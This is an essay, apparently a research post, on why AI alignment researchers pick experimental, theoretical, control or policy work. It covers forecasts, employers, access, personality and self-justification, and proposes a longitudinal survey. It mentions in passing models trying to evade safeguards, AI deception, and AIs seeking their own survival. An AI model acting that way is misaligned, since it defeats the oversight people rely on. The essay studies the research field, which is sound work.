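One explanation is that their disagreement is too small to lead them to different approaches. Neither thinks alignment is solved or hopeless. Suppose an experimental project is worth doing whenever there is at least a 50% chance that experiments can solve the problem. Someone who puts that chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 90% will both do the project, while someone who puts it at 40% will not. A belief can therefore determine which approach a researcher chooses, even though large differences in that belief often don't affect the choice.

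Leike and Hubinger also both work at Anthropic, with the same models and many of the same colleagues, which may explain their agreement more than either man's reasoning does. Their differences match their beliefs. Leike emphasises failures that current models already show, while Hubinger emphasises threats that have barely appeared. Their beliefs about difficulty seem to have less effect on which broad approach they support than on which problems they emphasise.

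### The same estimates, different work

The reverse also happens. Consider two imaginary researchers who both expect AGI in 2033 and think alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme. One experiments on model organisms and the other works on theory. They might each compare the two kinds of work with

value = effect × chance the findings hold for powerful AI × chance developers use them × skill

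In this invented example, experiments have an effect of 3, a 60% chance that their findings hold, and an 80% chance that the findings are used. For theory, the figures are 5, 50% and 30%. Each row after the first changes one premise.

| Premise changed | Value of experiments | Value of theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Findings from weak models have only a 20% chance of holding | 0.48 | 0.75 |
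| Success means aligning a superintelligence directly, which halves the effect of experiments | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Developers have only a 40% chance of using the experimental findings | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| The researcher is twice as good at theory | 1.44 | 1.50 |

Any one of these changes is enough to make theory the better choice, although the researchers still agree about difficulty and dates.

Researchers disagree about all of these premises. Soares, for instance, doubts that findings from weak models will hold for strong ones. Bowkis and colleagues explain that this is hard to settle because nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty on a test, and then have to judge how relevant the results are.

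Ajeya Cotra and Hubinger disagreed in their 2024 interviews about what counts as success. Cotra thought that tests of a model's behaviour could provide "up to 85% of what we need", and that interpretability would need breakthroughs to do better, which there might not be time for. Hubinger wanted to rule out deception altogether. Someone willing to settle for 85% has much less reason to pursue interpretability research that might take too long.

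Holly Elmore, another interviewee, disagreed with many of her colleagues about who would act on their work. She thought too many people in AI safety relied on private influence over developers, and she wanted the public to pressure governments instead. If she is right, a safety method that depends on companies choosing to use it is less valuable than its inventors think.

Richard Ngo largely refused to reason this way. When the interviewer asked how better science would prevent a catastrophe, he replied that he could make up answers but mostly tried not to, because it is "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps". Someone who chooses research on that basis would probably not change their work in response to a new forecast.

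The interviews also include some of the reasoning that the two beliefs are supposed to produce. Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies, and he favoured research on how to monitor computing power. So both beliefs can be among a researcher's actual reasons, even if they are rarely enough on their own.

### Employers, access and temperament

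Where researchers work may predict their views better than any argument does. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports an average answer of 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI. Only 27 people named an employer, five of them from MIRI, so the figures are rough. Views clustered by employer, but it is unclear from these figures whether the employers selected people who already held those views or the employees acquired them at work.

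An employer also determines which tools a researcher has. Someone without access to the internals of a leading company's newest model cannot repeat that company's interpretability experiments, however valuable she thinks they are. Training programmes may steer people even earlier. One summit respondent thought most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. If so, many newcomers learn companies' methods before they have settled views on how hard alignment is.

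Personality may matter too. A statistical model by Berg and colleagues predicted respondents' positions on alignment questions better than chance from their scores on personality and moral values. Respondents who preferred small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones were slightly more supportive of theory. This is surprising because theory usually takes the longest to produce results. Berg and colleagues suggest that such people may feel less urgency about alignment. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and it could easily be a coincidence because the study compared many traits with many opinions.

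### When the work shapes the estimate

Working on an approach can change the beliefs used to justify it. A control researcher who spends their time watching models try to evade safeguards may come to expect deception everywhere. A theorist who has trained for years has a motive to keep believing that experiments are not enough. Both would sincerely cite these beliefs as reasons for their work, even though the work came first.

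A comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* shows how hard it is to judge such estimates from outside. The commenter, who admitted bias, complained that respondents greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the American government. Either side could be right, but each may be most aware of the benefits of the work it knows best.

Researchers' work can change their beliefs without biasing them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders by working on them, whereas self-justification would have made the team more confident. Such experience is some of the best evidence about how hard a problem is. A researcher has more reason to suspect bias if every result, good or bad, makes her own project seem more important.

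In Field's survey, people who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar things such as survival, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read it.

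Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave respondents one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading may do little to change someone's estimate, but the experiment did not test the effect of several years in a job.

Like-minded people also gather in the same places. One commenter thought the summit's guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter, on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, noticed that the interviewees' complaints came from two camps, one that wanted the field to be less theoretical and insular and one that wanted it to be more independent of AI companies and more focused on policy.

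People who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and seldom attend such events. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that researchers in different subfields can use the same word, "alignment", but differ in their motives and scope. Surveys of "alignment researchers" may therefore miss people who fit the first prediction because their different estimates led them to different work.

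Selection also makes agreement less informative. If ten colleagues all think alignment is manageable, their agreement is fairly good evidence if they reached that view independently, but worth little more than one opinion if their employer hired them partly because they held it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher's forecast changes, or when her project changes for an unrelated reason, such as her company closing her team.

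| Explanation | After her forecast changes | After her project changes for an unrelated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs drive the choice of work | She changes her work | Her estimates stay the same |
| Skills, funding or access drive it | She keeps her work | Her estimates stay the same |
| Work shapes beliefs | She keeps her work | Her estimates move towards ones that favour the new project |
| Employers select like-minded people | She may move to an employer who shares her new view | Her estimates stay the same, and already matched her employer's when she was hired |

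Several of these effects could apply to the same person, so a study would have to measure the strength of each. It would need to survey the same researchers repeatedly, before and after they change projects. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a similar survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to track experts' forecasts. A version for alignment researchers would also have to record their projects and employers, and ask separately whether they expect findings to carry over and whether they expect developers to use them.

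Such a study would be slow. A sample of about 120 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If 15% of researchers change projects each year, observing 120 changes in one year would require a panel of 800, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only about 600 full-time technical workers. A panel of 200 would need four years to observe that many changes, and the shortest forecasts have AGI arriving before then.

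A quicker option is to use a sudden change in the evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 caused some forecasters to shorten their timelines within weeks. The summit's organisers have timeline estimates that 59 people gave eight months earlier, so they could ask the same people for new estimates and see who has changed projects since. With so few people, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.36 or more. They would also have to reconstruct what each person was working on in February, because the published survey did not cover it.
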